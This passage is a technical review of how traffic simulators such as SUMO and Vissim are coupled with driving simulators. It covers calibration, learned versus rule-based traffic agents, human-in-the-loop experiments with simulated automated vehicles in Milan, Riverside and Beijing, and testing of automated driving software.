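Traffic simulators mostly model the decision to change lanes and not the movement itself (Wang, van Arem and colleagues, 2020, *A Hybrid Submicroscopic-Microscopic Traffic Flow Simulation Framework*). In SUMO, cars change lanes instantly by default. SUMO can also spread a lane change over several seconds at a constant sideways speed, but then the car starts and stops moving sideways abruptly.

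Klischat and colleagues replaced this with a smooth curve. If a car has to move a distance d sideways in a time D, its sideways speed after t seconds is

w(t) = 30d t²(D − t)²/D⁵

For a 3.2-metre lane and a four-second lane change, the sideways speed rises from zero to 1.5 m/s halfway through and falls back to zero. The sideways acceleration never exceeds about 1.2 m/s², which an ordinary car can easily manage. At 30 m/s the car should point up to three degrees towards the new lane. The interface software has to add this rotation, or the car will seem to slide sideways.

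SUMO's alternative "sublane" model simulates lane changes as gradual movements, so the surrounding cars can react to a car that is halfway between lanes. They cannot do this if the software smooths only the displayed movement.

Turns at junctions need similar smoothing, and the car's speed has to suit the curve. A car that takes a bend with a 10-metre radius at 10 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can provide, so the turn would look wrong even on a smooth path.

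The interface also needs a rule for when to switch on a car's brake lights. If they come on whenever the car slows down, a Vissim car that drifts back and forth behind its leader will flash them every few seconds, although its driver is only easing off the accelerator. The default deceleration during this drifting is 0.25 m/s², so the lights should come on only at a clearly higher deceleration.

Xu and colleagues note that traffic simulators also simplify acceleration and braking and ignore rain, snow and poor visibility. If the participant drives on a wet road, the surrounding cars may still brake as if it were dry. In Tuscaloosa, the researchers used the IDM only to set the subject vehicle's target speed and let a detailed vehicle model try to follow it. With reduced grip, the simulation showed a potential crash at a traffic light.

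The lack of driving errors in simulated traffic is harder to correct. In *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Nalic, Li and colleagues (2020) used Vissim traffic that they had calibrated on an Austrian test road. Critical situations were rare, which they attribute to the simulated drivers not making mistakes. They therefore studied motorway accidents from 2009 to 2018 and wrote external driver code that imitates common errors.

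In one set of tests, the code makes a vehicle brake when it is ahead of the test car, in the same lane and within a range that grows with the test car's speed. The code stops triggering each type of event after a fixed number of occurrences, so that no one type repeats throughout the drive.

The method saves a lot of driving time, but it makes errors far more common near the test car than on real roads. A human participant would probably notice within minutes that cars keep braking in front of them, and would start to leave a larger gap. For studies with people, it seems better to let the traffic run normally for most of the drive and trigger an error only once or twice.

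SUMO cannot simulate some common behaviour. Liang lists drivers creeping forward to show that they want to go, three-point turns, swerving around obstacles, pedestrians crossing away from crossings and cyclists riding against the traffic. These gaps matter a great deal on busy city streets but little on motorways.

### Automated vehicles in the traffic model

*Evolution of Traffic Microsimulation* (Raju and Farah, 2021) finds that researchers represent automated vehicles either by changing the parameters of the simulator's driver models or by replacing those models with separate control code.

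It is easier to change the parameters, for example by giving an automated vehicle a shorter time gap and less random variation in speed. PTV Group added a model of this kind to Vissim. According to PTV Group's *New driving behavior model for automated vehicles*, the car closes in on the desired distance and stays there, instead of drifting around it as a human driver does.

The choice of parameters can determine the result before the simulation is run. Suppose cars 5 metres long travel at 30 m/s, with a minimum gap of 2 metres. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, each car takes up 52 metres of road, and a lane carries about 2,080 cars an hour. With a time gap of 0.8 seconds, each takes up 31 metres, and the lane carries about 3,480. If a study assumes the shorter gap and then reports a large rise in capacity, most of that rise comes from the assumption.

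Kesting and colleagues assumed a more modest system that drives much like a person and changes its settings only in certain traffic conditions. In their simulations, each additional 1% of equipped vehicles raised capacity by about 0.3%.

Separate control code can reproduce a particular system's behavior, including its planning. The code can be a motion planner, as in the work of Klischat and colleagues, or a trained policy, like the one that drives the automated vehicles in the Milan simulator. Raju and Farah note that such code usually runs more slowly than built-in models. This limits how many vehicles can use it in a simulation with a human in the loop.

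Both methods need data on real automated vehicles, but such data are scarce. Zeidler, Buck and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology find that studies give little information about where their assumptions come from. When researchers calibrated their models with real data, the data were often not representative.

*Modeling Automated Driving in Microscopic Traffic Simulations for Traffic Performance Evaluations* (Farah, Postigo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same lack of explanation and asks researchers to consider the law, the users, the vehicle, its sensors, its communication links and the road infrastructure. Users can matter as much as the technology, since the owner of a car with adaptive cruise control may choose a longer time gap than the engineers expected. If the system hands control back to the driver partway through a trip, the simulation needs to switch to a human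 driver model.

### Calibration

To calibrate the simulation, engineers compare its output with measurements of real traffic and adjust the parameters until the difference is as small as possible. They can compare aggregate values, such as flows and average speeds, or the movements of individual vehicles, such as the gaps they keep. Nalic and colleagues used both kinds of measurement.

The simulated detectors need to work like the real ones. If equal numbers of cars pass a detector at 10 m/s and 30 m/s, it records an average speed of 20 m/s. But the average speed of the cars on the road at any moment is 15 m/s, because slow cars spend longer on each stretch. Dividing the flow by the detector's average would therefore underestimate the traffic density by a quarter.

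Changing many parameters at once can make the simulated flow match the measured flow even when the parameter values are wrong, since a shorter time gap and a shorter standstill distance both increase the flow. The Texas Department of Transportation's guide *Vissim Calibration* recommends changing only three of the Wiedemann 99 following parameters: the standstill distance, the time gap and the range within which the following distance drifts.

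A simulation can match traffic totals well and still contain unrealistic drivers. Treiber and colleagues simulated German motorway sections of up to 13 km, using flows and speeds measured only at the two ends. By varying the time gap alone, they reproduced all the kinds of congestion they had observed, at least qualitatively. They used the original Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which brakes at 7.5 m/s² when a slightly slower car cuts in. Their simulations did not include lane changes, so the comparison could not reveal this unrealistic braking.

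Careful tuning does not guarantee realistic gaps. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) tuned Wiedemann 99 for Vissim and found that the simulated vehicles still followed more closely, on average, than real ones. In a driving simulator, realistic individual gaps and braking rates matter more than realistic hourly flow, because the participant directly experiences the gaps and braking.

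### SUMO compared with learned drivers

Liang's benchmark, from December 2025, tests how realistically individual vehicles move in SUMO. It uses the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the realism of the vehicles' speeds and accelerations, their interactions (such as distances and collisions) and how well they stay on the road.

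The competing simulators were trained on large sets of recorded traffic. SUMO used its default car-following model and the sublane model. Liang fitted some of these models' parameters to the one second of recorded data for each vehicle and drew the others at random. Liang also ran SUMO and two of the competing simulators for 60 seconds.

| Simulator | Overall realism, 8 s | Speed and acceleration, 8 s | Interaction, 8 s | Staying on the road, 8 s | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
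|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| BehaviorGPT | 0.747 | 0.433 | 0.800 | 0.859 | – | – |
| GUMP | 0.743 | 0.478 | 0.789 | 0.836 | – | – |
| MVTE | 0.730 | 0.450 | 0.771 | 0.838 | – | – |
| VBD | 0.720 | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | – | – |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |

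SUMO came last overall, with 87% of SMART's score. It did worst on speed and acceleration, with 74% of SMART's score. Its interaction score was slightly better than TrafficBots'. In the best of the 32 runs, SUMO's vehicles were on average 5.8 metres from their real positions, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 metres for the others.

Only part of this difference comes from the driver model. SUMO needs a route for every vehicle, and the Waymo data contain none, so Liang had to guess them. Converting the maps also introduced errors. In a coupled simulation, the researchers choose the routes and build the road themselves, so these problems would be much smaller.

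Over 60 seconds, SUMO was far more stable than TrafficBots and left the road about a third as often as SMART. SMART had slightly fewer collisions than SUMO, but Liang shows one SMART run in which cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collided in the junction. In a TrafficBots run, one car ignored a stop sign and another drove off the road and kept going. Small errors put a learned driver model in situations unlike its training data, where it makes larger errors.

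A simulator experiment may last twenty minutes. In that time, 48 vehicles around the participant would leave the road about 7 times in SUMO and 20 times in SMART, if the 60-second rates are shares of vehicles and stay constant. The true difference could be larger, because errors in learned simulators tend to accumulate.

For long drives, rule-based traffic therefore still seems the better choice. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, against 8 million in the tested version of SMART, which makes it easier to run in real time and to find out why a car braked. SUMO's stiff speed changes matter most in the few seconds when a participant merges or crosses another car's path. Liang suggests combining the two, using rules to keep the traffic stable and learned drivers to make it more realistic. The benchmark did not include a human driver, so it is unclear how well learned drivers would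 respond to a participant who behaves unlike anyone in their training data.

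## Experiments with human drivers among simulated automated vehicles

Researchers can put a human driver among simulated automated vehicles to study how that person drives and what they think of the other cars. The three best-documented experiments with a full traffic simulator had twelve, two and seven volunteers, so their methods are more useful than their average results.

### The Milan roundabout

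Engineers at Politecnico di Milano wanted to know whether drivers would notice a change in the share of CAVs around them, and whether they would feel safe and comfortable. In *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop*, twelve people drove through a single-lane, three-arm roundabout. The simulation contained forty vehicles, including the participant's car. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the simulated human-driven vehicles, and separately trained software controlled the CAVs.

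At each arm, participants waited in a queue of about three to five cars, entered the roundabout and left at the second exit. This route took them past one entry, where they could watch other cars waiting to join. They drove it twice from each arm, once with 20% CAVs and once with 80%. Nobody told them that some of the cars were automated. Afterwards they said which situation had smoother traffic, which felt safer and which they preferred.

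The engineers had trained the CAVs' software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Here the aim was to get through the roundabout quickly. Previati, Mastinu and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, give the average time that a vehicle needed to get from any entrance to any exit:

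| Share of CAVs | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (s) | 6.33 | 6.27 | 5.88 | 5.26 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.66 |

More than two-thirds of the improvement comes between 50% and 70%. The two cases in the experiment lie on either side of this range. Vehicles crossed the roundabout 1.55 seconds faster in the 80% case, a quarter of the crossing time, so there was a difference for the drivers to notice.

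Their answers were much less clear. The last column of the table gives the result of a sign test, which is the probability that the people who saw a difference would split at least this unevenly if each chose by tossing a coin.

| | 20% CAVs | 80% CAVs | No difference | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother traffic | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Felt safer | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Preferred overall | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |

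For the overall preference, nine people chose a side. Nine coin tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, of which 84 give exactly six heads, 36 give seven, 9 give eight and one gives nine. Counting uneven splits in both directions,

p = 2 × (84 + 36 + 9 + 1)/512 ≈ 0.51

A split of 6 to 3 or more would therefore occur about half the time even if nobody had a real preference. The engineers call it a slight trend and say that the panel was too small for conclusions. Previati and colleagues are more hopeful and write that the majority of drivers perceived better traffic flow with more CAVs. In fact it was six out of twelve, and four thought the opposite. (Their table also lists six people with no overall preference, which would make fifteen answers from twelve drivers. The figure of three in the other paper fits.)

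A larger experiment could show whether drivers prefer the 80% case. If two-thirds of those with a preference really favoured it, researchers would need about 70 participants with a preference to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If a quarter of all participants saw no difference, as in Milan, the experiment would need more than 90 in total.

Even with more participants, the experiment would be limited because all forty vehicles, including the ordinary ones, shared their paths, speeds and accelerations by radio. On a real road with 20% CAVs, most of the other cars would send nothing, so the software would have much less information.

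The software had also trained only among IDM cars, which brake early and hard when someone cuts in, so it could have learned to enter gaps that a person would consider rude or dangerous. Participants said that the other vehicles interacted correctly with theirs, which is some evidence against this. But each participant made only six short crossings, and neither paper reports how close the cars came or how hard anyone braked.

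### How the Riverside merging algorithm works

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Toyota studied a motorway merge and published the rules that their CAVs follow. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, link SUMO to the game engine Unity. Unity moves the CAVs, SUMO moves the ordinary cars, and both use a copy of a real slip road in Riverside. Every 0.02 seconds, each CAV goes through these steps:

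1. It projects its own position and those of the vehicles on its radar one step ahead. Any vehicle that would come closer than a safe distance counts as a conflict.
2. If the CAV is on the motorway and the next lane has enough room, it changes lanes and avoids the conflict.
3. Otherwise it sends the other vehicle an invitation by radio. A vehicle that replies is a CAV, and one that does not reply is an ordinary car.
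4. It calculates the acceleration it would need to go first and to go second, and gives each option a cost based on collision risk and lost speed.
5. It takes the cheaper role, or agrees on the roles with the other CAV.
6. It accelerates or brakes accordingly, and changes lanes once it is safe to do so.

The collision risk depends on two times. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and the time headway h is the gap divided by the following car's speed. When the gap is closing, the risk is

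risk = ½[(1 − tanh(TTC/H)) + (1 − tanh(h/H))]

where H is a safe headway of 3 seconds. A TTC of 6 seconds and a headway of 1.5 seconds give a risk of 0.29, while 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds give 0.63. The formula needs the headway because two cars a metre apart at almost the same speed have a very long TTC, which would make them look safe.

The choice of roles is a small game. Suppose the car on the slip road has a cost of 0.3 if it goes first and 0.6 if it goes second, and the motorway car has a cost of 0.3 if it goes first and 0.4 if it goes second. Each car would do better by going first. If both are CAVs, they choose the order with the lower total cost. The total is 0.7 if the slip-road car goes first and 0.9 if the motorway car does, so the slip-road car goes first.

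If the motorway car is ordinary, the CAV on the slip road compares only its own costs and again tries to go first. The other driver may also try to go first. The CAV can only measure the gap with its radar and repeat the calculation at the next step.

For cars on the slip road, the researchers added a risk that grows as the car nears the end of the lane, to represent the driver's growing urgency. In the 2021 formula, however, this term has the same value whether the car goes first or second, so its size cannot change how the two options compare. But because the formula averages this term with the collision risk, collision risk counts half as much for a car on the slip road as for one on the motorway, however much of the lane remains.

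After the choice, a control formula sets the acceleration of the car that goes second. In simplified notation it is

a = k[s − v(T + τ) − γ(v − u)]

Here s is the gap between the car and the vehicle it will follow, v is the car's speed, and u is that vehicle's speed. T is the desired time gap, τ is the radio delay, and k and γ are constants that set the strength of the response. The car brakes if the gap is too short or closing, so it can open a space before the other vehicle has changed lanes.

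Liao and colleagues first tested the method without a human driver. With 3,400 vehicles an hour, the average speed of vehicles from the slip road rose from 9.1 m/s without CAVs to 13.6 m/s with 30% CAVs and 19.0 m/s with 100%. Their fuel consumption fell by 54%, from 167.5 to 77.2 grams per mile. The abstract gives a reduction of 77%, apparently by mistaking the 77.2 grams per mile for a percentage.

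### Two drivers and 48 merges

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Co-Simulation Platform for Modeling and Evaluating Connected and Automated Vehicles*, then had two people drive the same merge using three monitors, a gaming steering wheel and pedals. Each made 24 drives, one for each combination of three CAV shares (0%, 50% and 100%), two traffic levels, two starting points (the motorway or the slip road), and driving with or without advice. For drives with advice, the merging algorithm displayed a suggested speed and lane changes on the windscreen.

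The researchers measured aggressiveness with a "driver rank" from −1 (mildest) to 1 (most aggressive). It combines the variation in a driver's speed and acceleration, scaled against the other drives. These are the first driver's ranks when joining medium traffic from the slip road:

| Share of CAVs | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.68 |
| 100% | −0.64 | −0.69 |

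The second driver's rank at 50% fell from −0.33 without advice to −0.67 with it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that drivers become less aggressive when there are more CAVs and when they receive advice, and that advice has more effect on aggressive drivers.

The numbers fit these conclusions, but each comes from a single drive, and the last conclusion rests on one comparison between two people. There is also at least one misprint. The table gives a motorway drive a rank of +0.37, probably with a minus sign missing, since the text describes motorway drives as milder than those from the slip road.

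A more basic problem is that the measure also depends on the surrounding traffic. If ordinary traffic keeps slowing and speeding up, even a patient driver has to do the same and will rank higher. In the runs without a human driver, CAVs made the traffic faster and removed much of its stop-and-go movement. A driver's lower rank among CAVs may therefore result from smoother traffic rather than a change in the driver. The gaps that drivers accepted when merging would be a better measure, because drivers decide for themselves which gaps to accept.

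### A car driver meets a truck driver

In both the Milan and Riverside experiments, the participant was the only human driver. In *Connectivity-Based Cooperative Ramp Merging in Multimodal and Mixed Traffic Environment*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) connected two driving simulators to SUMO, one for a car and one for a heavy truck, to test whether the merging algorithm could help the two drivers make room for each other. A truck needs more help than a car because it accelerates more slowly, at no more than 1.3 m/s² in this simulation, compared with 3 m/s² for the car.

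The researchers adapted the algorithm by raising the truck's safe headway H from 3 to 4 seconds and adding a penalty for hard braking and acceleration. This time the surrounding cars were all ordinary SUMO vehicles rather than automated ones, and the algorithm only suggested speeds to the two human drivers.

Seven volunteers took turns driving the car, and a member of the research team drove the truck. Each volunteer made eight drives, half on the motorway and half on the slip road. Depending on the drive, both drivers, one of them or neither received advice. The researchers recorded the shortest time headway to the vehicle ahead during each merge and the standard deviation of the driver's speed. The table gives the medians.

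| | Shortest headway without advice (s) | With advice (s) | Speed variation without advice (m/s) | With advice (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on motorway | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Car on slip road | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Truck on motorway | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Truck on slip road | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Headway changed greatly only for the car on the motorway, where it increased by 135%. Wu and colleagues report an increase of 57% because they divided by the new value instead of the old one.

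The speed records show how this happened. Drivers on the motorway usually sped up to get past the truck when they had no advice, but with advice they usually slowed down early and left it a gap.

Part of the effect may come from the set-up. To make the car and truck meet in the drives without advice, the researchers placed another vehicle in front of each driver. A participant who sped up to pass the truck could have come close to that vehicle, so the 0.75 seconds may partly measure the distance to it.

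The participants also knew they should try to follow the advice. One driver ignored it, and that drive looked much like one without advice. The results therefore show what the algorithm can achieve with cooperative drivers. The truck results come from only one person, who had 56 drives in which to learn the merge.

### Why it helps to link several drivers

A simulation in which the truck driver is the only person can miss behavior like that of the drivers who sped up to pass the truck, because SUMO's simulated vehicles might never close the gap on purpose.

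When a simulation has only one human driver, researchers cannot see how a second person would respond if the first brakes for a CAV or blocks it, because a formula controls the car behind. Calvert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, finds that existing simulation tools mainly use simple rules that do not represent the complexity of such interactions. Adding more human drivers lets researchers observe these reactions instead of modeling them.

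The choice of CAV algorithm can depend on how human drivers respond to it. Yue, Abdel-Aty and Wang (2022), in *Effects of connected and autonomous vehicle merging behavior*, linked several driving simulators so that people on the motorway could respond both to a merging CAV and to one another. The merging algorithms affected the drivers very differently. One that followed a reference trajectory seemed to do better than one based on social psychology, which considered only the vehicles on the slip road. An algorithm that considers only those vehicles might merge smoothly itself but make the drivers behind it brake.

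Linked simulators can also let researchers compare a driver model with a human driver instead of with another model. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), one person drives along a lane while a second car, controlled by either another person or a driver model, overtakes and cuts in. Researchers can then compare how the first person reacts in each case.

The drawback is that people are hard to coordinate. If two drivers reach a merge three seconds apart, there may be no conflict to study, so Wu and colleagues needed the extra vehicles in front. Twenty people in pairs also provide only ten independent encounters. Using the same truck driver every time makes the encounters more comparable but doesn't show how other truck drivers would behave.

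The technical side seems easier. The Milan engineers have already connected a desktop simulator for a second driver in trial runs, although their published experiment had only one driver at a time.

### Miniature cars at Tsinghua University

The most elaborate set-up with several drivers is a testbed at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its virtual cars drive in Unity and SCANeR rather than in a standard traffic simulator such as SUMO or Vissim. A cloud server combines them with real miniature cars on a 9-by-5-metre model road. People or control software can drive either kind of car, and all the cars can react to one another.

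Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a line of eight cars, three of them 1:14-scale miniatures and five virtual. People drove four of the cars, three with gaming steering wheels and one in a simulator cab on a moving platform. One of these drivers saw the road through a camera on a miniature car. The camera could not show virtual cars, but the car directly ahead was physical.

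The other four were CAVs. The control formula for those behind the first car was, in simplified notation,

a = k₀(s − d) + k₁(v₁ − v) + k₂(vₚ − v)

where s is the distance to the car ahead, d the desired distance, v the CAV's own speed, v₁ the speed of the first car in the line and vₚ the speed of the car directly ahead. The constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the CAV responds to each difference. Because it receives v₁ by radio, a CAV near the back can start to slow down before the cars in between have done so.

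In the first experiment, the leading car drove at 10 km/h and briefly changed its speed by 3 km/h. The CAVs reduced the disturbance, while the human drivers amplified it, especially the last driver in the line. In the second, the leading car slowed to 1 km/h, held that speed for 20 seconds and sped up again. The CAVs again kept the disturbance from growing out of control, but there were three collisions.

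All speeds are converted to full scale, so both experiments took place at little more than walking pace. In the second experiment, the leading car braked at only 0.28 m/s² and took about nine seconds to slow down. The drivers also knew the plan beforehand and were told to drive conservatively.

Dong and colleagues take the collisions as a sign that rear-end crashes could still happen when half the vehicles are CAVs. That is true in principle, but a crash during such gentle braking suggests that the drivers may have had trouble judging distances on their screens, which would make the collisions better evidence about the simulators than about the CAVs.

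The difference between human drivers and CAVs is more convincing, since it agrees with a test of the same control formula in real cars. However, each experiment was run only once, with one group of drivers, and there was no run without CAVs for comparison. The last driver was also the only one in the cab, so the driver, the equipment or both may have caused the larger swings.

The miniature cars' speeds fluctuated noticeably more than those of the virtual cars because of noise and disturbances in the physical equipment. A control method that works only with virtual cars that move perfectly smoothly would probably fail with the miniature ones.

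### Larger samples and recognisable cars

Other driving simulator studies have recruited more people, usually to answer a narrower question. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Car-Following Behavior of Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed-Flow Traffic*, collected data from 72 participants to study how people follow other cars in traffic with CAVs. They compared CAVs that damp disturbances, CAVs that amplify them and CAVs that drive like people, and used the data to calibrate car-following models. The data provide some of the measurements that models of mixed traffic lack.

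Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, had 51 people drive on a three-lane motorway to compare driving next to a lane reserved for CAVs with driving in mixed traffic. *TGLD* (2025) describes an experiment with 36 drivers, half of them aggressive and half defensive according to a questionnaire, who met an automated car merging onto a motorway. Recruiting equal numbers of both types is a much better way to study differences in driving style than comparing two individuals. That experiment also ran in SCANeR, without a traffic simulator.

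*Driver Behavior at a Freeway Merge to Mixed Traffic* (Chityala, Sobanjo and colleagues, 2020) shows the clearest effect on merging. Older drivers accepted an average gap of 2.72 seconds when the motorway had no CAVs and 1.55 seconds when half the vehicles were CAVs. There were also a few collisions. The drivers may have trusted the traffic more, or they may have had fewer long gaps to choose from. To tell which, researchers would need to record the gaps that drivers rejected as well as those they accepted.

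Trust can affect how people drive around automated cars only if they know which cars are automated. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, people followed a real automated car. When they could recognise it, some followed it differently from a human-driven car, and the researchers divided them into believers, sceptics and people who did not care. When the two cars looked the same, people did not follow them significantly differently. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) separates the effects of the leading car's appearance and driving style by varying them independently in a driving simulator.

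In the Milan experiment, participants did not know about the CAVs, so their answers can only reflect how the cars drove. Even with enough participants, this design could not show whether people would accept cars they knew were automated. In the Riverside merges with two drivers, by contrast, the CAVs were red and the ordinary cars white, so the drivers could have learned to treat them differently.

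## Testing automated driving software and vehicle communication

In the Milan and Riverside experiments, a person drove the subject vehicle and the automation was in the cars around it. Engineers who develop automated vehicles usually need their software to drive the subject vehicle instead, while the traffic simulator supplies the other road users. A person needs to sit in the cab only if the test concerns how a driver supervises the software or takes over from it.

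### What the software receives and returns

Automated driving software usually works in three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning sets a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The simplest tests skip perception. A traffic simulator holds the exact position and speed of every road user, so the interface can pass them directly to the planning stage as an object list. In *Co-simulation of the virtual vehicle in virtual traffic considering tactical driver decisions*, Kaths, Schott and Chucholowski (2019) collect such a list from SUMO for DYNA4, a program that simulates one vehicle in detail. To save computing time, they keep only the 40 nearest road users. Their test motorway carried 5,400 vehicles an hour on three lanes. At 25 m/s that is 60 vehicles per kilometre, so the list covers about 330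 metres ahead and behind.

A more demanding test includes perception. OpenCDA, an open-source framework that combines CARLA and SUMO, puts simulated sensors on the car, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The perception stage must find the other vehicles in the sensor data before later stages can produce commands for CARLA to carry out (Xu, Guo and colleagues, *OpenCDA*, 2021). Users can replace any stage with their own code and see how the change affects the whole drive.

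An object list includes even a pedestrian hidden from cameras behind a parked van, so software that relies on the list may brake in time in the simulation but too late on the road. With simulated sensors, the pedestrian appears in the data only after stepping out, and slow detection lengthens the stopping distance. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a half-second delay adds 7 metres.

Exact lists are still useful for finding planning errors. If the car has perfect data but pulls into a gap that is too short, perception did not cause the error. Simulated sensors reveal only problems that their designers have modelled. If the model leaves out the spray behind lorries, the test cannot show that spray blinds the camera.

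Testers must make a similar choice about how the simulator carries out the software's output. If the simulator moves the car exactly as planned, the test cannot reveal that a real vehicle would respond too slowly. *Real-Sim Interface* (Shao, Deter and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a central controller that sent speed commands to two heavy lorries at a merge. Compared with the simple vehicles in SUMO, the detailed lorry models slowed down late, overshot the commanded speed and briefly lost speed during a gear change.

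| Link to the software | Faults it can reveal | Faults it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact object list | Poor choice of gap, speed or lane | Missed, late or false detections |
| Simulated camera, lidar and radar | Detection errors as well | Errors with causes that the sensor model omits |
| Planned movement applied directly | Conflicts between planned paths | Late braking and overshoot |
| Commands sent through a vehicle model | Plans that the vehicle cannot follow | Errors in the vehicle model itself |

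Real-Sim, which supplied the lorry example, comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and can connect many tools. One layer collects data from the traffic simulator, and other programs subscribe over an ordinary network connection to data on the vehicles, traffic lights or road detectors they need. With 20 programs connected, the data made the round trip in less than 0.05 seconds, or half the traffic simulator's time step. These programs only sent back the values they had received, so the figure excludes the time a detailed vehicle model needs for its calculations.

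### Automated speed control

Adaptive cruise control controls only speed, so a test also needs a driver to steer. Kaths and colleagues used a simulated driver that took its lane changes from SUMO. On a 5 km stretch of the A9 motorway near Munich, a car with a target speed of 25 m/s and cautious lane-change settings spent about 62% of its time in the right lane. With a target speed of 50 m/s and more aggressive settings, it spent 7% of its time there and over 70% in the left lane. It averaged only 31.5 m/s because other traffic held it up and it accelerated slowly. The cruise control was the same in both cases, so a report on such a system's performance should also describe the simulated driver.

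The Braunschweig team designed a test in which a person steers. By 2019 SUMO's cars could appear in SILAB, which had not been possible a year earlier, and the team converted SILAB's road modules to SUMO through OpenDRIVE. Barthauer and Hafner (2019), in *Testing an Adaptive Cruise Controller with coupled traffic and driving simulations*, describe a cruise control that receives the future states of the next traffic light. It estimates the earliest and latest times at which the car could reach the stop line, then follows one of four rules:

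- If the light will stay red throughout this interval, the car stops.
- If it will stay green, the car drives through.
- If it will turn green, the car slows down and arrives a few moments after the change.
- If it will turn red, the car brakes gently.

Suppose the car is 200 metres from the line and can travel at 30 to 50 km/h, so it could arrive in 14 to 24 seconds. If the light turns green after 20 seconds, the car can drive at about 34 km/h and reach the line one second later without stopping. If the light is green now and turns red after 20 seconds, the fourth rule makes the car brake, even though at 50 km/h it would have crossed more than five seconds before the change. Some drivers would probably find this irritating, and a test with people could show how many.

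A windscreen display shows the driver the cruise control's speed, the next signal colour and a countdown to it. The first part of the experiment would measure how fast participants like to approach a junction when they drive with the display alone. In the second part, the cruise control would control the speed. To get enough examples of all four cases, the interface sets SUMO's lights to a chosen phase as the car approaches. Between encounters, SUMO's cars circle on loops of road that the designers can hide behind buildings.

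Barthauer and Hafner published this design before running the experiment, so their paper has no results from drivers. Their countdown would also have been unrealistically reliable, because the software read it from a fixed signal plan. Many real traffic lights respond to traffic, so a countdown can change partway through. Shao and colleagues show one way to simulate such lights, by letting a physical signal controller run one of four junctions in a SUMO model of a road in Chattanooga. SUMO signalled the controller when cars passed simulated detectors, and the controller switched the lights as it would on a real street.

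Hou and colleagues, the Buffalo team, tested automated speed control by asking 30 participants how closely they were willing to follow another car while the system controlled their speed. The average minimum gap was between 1.12 and 1.26 seconds and hardly changed between 25 and 65 mph. The standard deviation was about half a second. If the answers followed a normal distribution, roughly three-quarters of drivers would reject the 0.8-second gap used earlier to calculate the large capacity gain. If owners can choose their own setting, the actual gain may therefore be much smaller than the gain assumed in a traffic model.

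### Provoking dangerous situations at Graz

Nalic and colleagues at Graz University of Technology tested a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic lane changing in the vehicle simulator CarMaker. Vissim supplied the traffic, with the imitated driving errors described earlier. These errors were based on four common types of accident on Austrian motorways: collisions with a moving vehicle, collisions with a stationary one, and lane changes with and without a collision.

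The code makes vehicles brake within bands that begin two, four and six seconds ahead of the car at its current speed, or 60, 120 and 180 metres ahead at 30 m/s. The vehicle in the car's own lane can brake alone or together with vehicles in the other lanes. Braking in every lane is a harsher test because the car cannot escape by changing lanes. The code can make vehicles brake like a human driver, who brakes hard at first and then eases off, or like a cruise control, which builds up its braking gradually.

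To create a cut-in, the code waits until a vehicle is passing the test car on either side, then moves it in front of the car over six seconds. Vissim then resumes control of the vehicle. Cut-ins are at least five minutes apart. The software also saves the movements of all the vehicles involved, so engineers can turn a dangerous moment into a repeatable test.

The researchers simulated 5,000 kilometres of driving without the added errors and 5,000 with them. They graded situations by how much time the car had left to brake and how hard it would have to brake.

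| Situations in 5,000 km | Ordinary traffic | With added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly critical | 937 | 3,257 |
| Very critical | 298 | 2,157 |
| Collisions | 0 or 59 | 625 |

The paper is inconsistent about collisions in ordinary traffic, giving 59 in the text and none in the table. Either way, the method clearly produces more material for testing, since very critical situations became seven times as common.

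The 625 collisions are harder to interpret. At an average of 100 km/h, the drive would take 50 hours, enough time for at most 600 cut-ins. Even a crash at every cut-in would not account for all the collisions. But the braking was gentle, at no more than 1.7 m/s². If a vehicle 60 metres ahead brakes at that rate for 12 seconds and the test car does the same one second later, the gap shrinks by only about 20 metres. A working cruise control should manage this easily. The published totals do not separate the possible causes, so engineers would need to check whether the software failed, a Vissim vehicle drove into the test car, or the program counted some crashes twice.

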